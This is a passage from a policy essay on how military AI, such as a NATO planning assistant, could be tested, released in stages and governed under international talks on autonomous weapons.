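| Operations | In two exercises it saved time without adding serious errors, even when a team planted false documents | The commander; evaluators can stop the release, and a senior official can overrule them for 90 days | A serious error reaches an order; logs are missing; a new version arrives; six months pass without a renewed approval |

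The exercises produce the most important evidence. Kreps recommends giving several units identical inputs and comparing their responses. Here, two groups of officers would each write 60 supply plans from the same documents, one group with the assistant and one without. Evaluators would hide traps in the documents, such as a bridge too weak for tanks. Suppose the assistant misses the traps in six plans and the officers catch five of the mistakes, so one bad plan gets through. If the other group lets two through, there is no sign that the assistant does harm. However, 60 plans are too few to prove that it is safe.

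In operations, the assistant could only draft plans, and it would link each claim to its source document. A commander who wanted it to rank targets would have to repeat the assurance process, because evidence of how it performs on fuel deliveries does not show how it would perform on air strikes.

The assistant would go through two months of initial tests, four of staff work and six of exercises, and reach operations after a year. That would just fit NATO's timetable for testing and integration. Staff would benefit from the third month onwards, instead of waiting the full year for a single long test to finish.

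Updates would be the hardest part. If the supplier releases four versions a year and the headquarters holds two suitable exercises, at least half the versions will never reach operations. A commander who wants the newest model within 30 days, as Hegseth does, would find that unacceptable. One compromise is to use the newest version for unclassified work and the last version that passed for operations.

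Moving the assistant from exercises to operations would still be risky, because an enemy who studies it for months may find a better deception than the documents evaluators forge.

### Field first and correct later

Some people reject this kind of sequence in wartime, arguing that a force under attack already knows where its old equipment fails, so it should field the new system and fix problems as they appear. Their best example is Ukraine's Delta. According to Kreps, developers changed the live system while units were fighting and delivered updates within days. India likewise deployed Akashteer, an AI-powered air-defence network, before it had fully settled the procedures for using it. Kreps says this brought a short-term advantage but left doctrine lagging.

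The argument is strong for Delta, because its users were in constant contact with its developers and could report problems at once. It is much weaker when nobody can see the errors. Israel's Gospel system generated targeting recommendations on a very large scale, and public reporting does not make clear what data it used. If a wrong recommendation kills a family and there is no record of why the software made it, the developers cannot learn what to correct. The people harmed by the first version also do not benefit from improvements in the second.

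Just Security also notes that engineers and officials use the time before a purchase to check a system's technical integrity. If a ministry shortens the process too far, it loses the chance to ask questions and intervene. Fielding first is therefore defensible when the need is urgent, users can see failures quickly, and someone can switch the system off before it does serious harm. Interceptors that attack drones over empty ground often meet those conditions, but software that selects buildings in a city as targets seldom does.

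### Uses that no test result would justify

Others, by contrast, reject the compromise because they want stricter limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding bans on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and on those that target human beings. The ICRC (2026) would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks. A house becomes a lawful target only because of how someone uses it, which is far harder for a sensor to detect than a tank. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) also calls for a ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control.

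The ban on unpredictable weapons in effect requires testing, since nobody can show that a weapon is predictable without trials. The ban on targeting people doesn't depend on test results. In Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, argues that such weapons reduce human beings to data and let a machine process decide who dies. He adds that a soldier may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon, and the weapon may not detect the change.

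Testers could try to measure how well a weapon recognises surrender, although people surrender in so many ways that the tests would always miss some. The argument from dignity would remain even if the weapon recognised surrender better than a frightened 19-year-old soldier. If machines did make fewer mistakes, a ban would lead to more deaths, and its supporters would have to argue that the principle justifies those deaths.

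Russia already argues along these lines. Its delegate said in September that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm and that the case for new restrictions was unconvincing, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate offered no evidence, but nobody has published a fair comparison that refutes the claim either. Until someone does, a ban on targeting people is easier to justify as a precaution than on grounds of accuracy.

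### What the international talks would require

None of the three main international efforts currently binds a state to test its AI to any particular standard.

At REAIM's February summit in A Coruña, states agreed to promote robust testing and to keep audit trails. They also agreed that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, with a degree of human involvement that takes account of fatigue and training. The text is voluntary. *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 endorsing countries, including 24 of NATO's 32 members, compared with more than 60 countries for the 2024 text. The United States has not endorsed it, and neither have Poland and the three Baltic states, which are on NATO's eastern flank. The summit ended without a decision on whether to hold another, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS,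 2026).

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. By that November, 47 states had endorsed it, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). They agreed that military AI should have well-defined uses and undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing" throughout its life. They also agreed that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses and that forces should be able to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not require a person to approve each strike. The commitments still stand, but the working groups that followed up on them stopped meeting after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

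Of the three, only the UN talks could produce a treaty. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In early September 2026 its expert group agreed on elements for a future instrument. An August draft had included testing in realistic conditions and a requirement that weapons be "adequately predictable and reliable", which the ICRC called essential. The final version does not mention predictability or reliability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

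According to the chair, the elements still require that people can understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. A state could hardly meet that requirement without testing. But if testing showed that a weapon picks the wrong target 40% of the time, the state could still claim to understand its effects.

The elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. American and Russian diplomats removed a provision requiring a person to check certain targets before a strike, according to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, an account of a Washington Post report. Türkiye stated that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control.

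The group's definition could cover more than intended. It includes any combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that, read literally, this could include a sensor in a network merely because its data might feed an autonomous weapon. Many of the sensors on NATO's eastern flank might then need a legal review as parts of a weapon.

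In November the convention's parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Seven countries, including NATO member Belgium, had proposed opening treaty negotiations, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the proposal failed. An alliance that relies on these talks to set its testing rules will wait until at least 2028.

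### What an alliance can do by itself

NATO could apply almost all the compromise proposals to its own systems without new national laws, although its members would have to agree and pay. It has much less power over national forces.

| Proposal | What NATO can do by itself | What needs national law or budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Graded scrutiny | Set risk levels for its own AI and offer them to members | Making them compulsory for national weapons |
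| Staged release | Set conditions for each stage in its headquarters and exercises | Applying them to national units outside NATO operations |
| Continuous benchmarking | Build shared tasks and retest its own models | National test data, ranges and staff |
| Independent evaluators | Let a team outside the project stop its own releases | Power to stop a national programme |
| Incident reporting | Require reports on its own systems and circulate warnings | Permission to share secrets; legal protection for people who report |
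| Contract terms | Write them into its own purchases and publish a model clause | National procurement rules and the price of the extra rights |
| Prohibitions | Refuse to buy or use certain systems itself | Binding bans on national forces, by law or treaty |

NATO cannot agree on a common ban for now because its members disagree about binding rules. Belgium wants to negotiate a treaty, the United States opposes binding rules, and Türkiye rejects using the experts' work as a step towards such rules.

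Incident reporting is the easiest place to start. If each headquarters reported the errors its staff caught, NATO would soon know which functions fail most often. Because NATO already controls Maven's updates, it could test those functions first before the next one.
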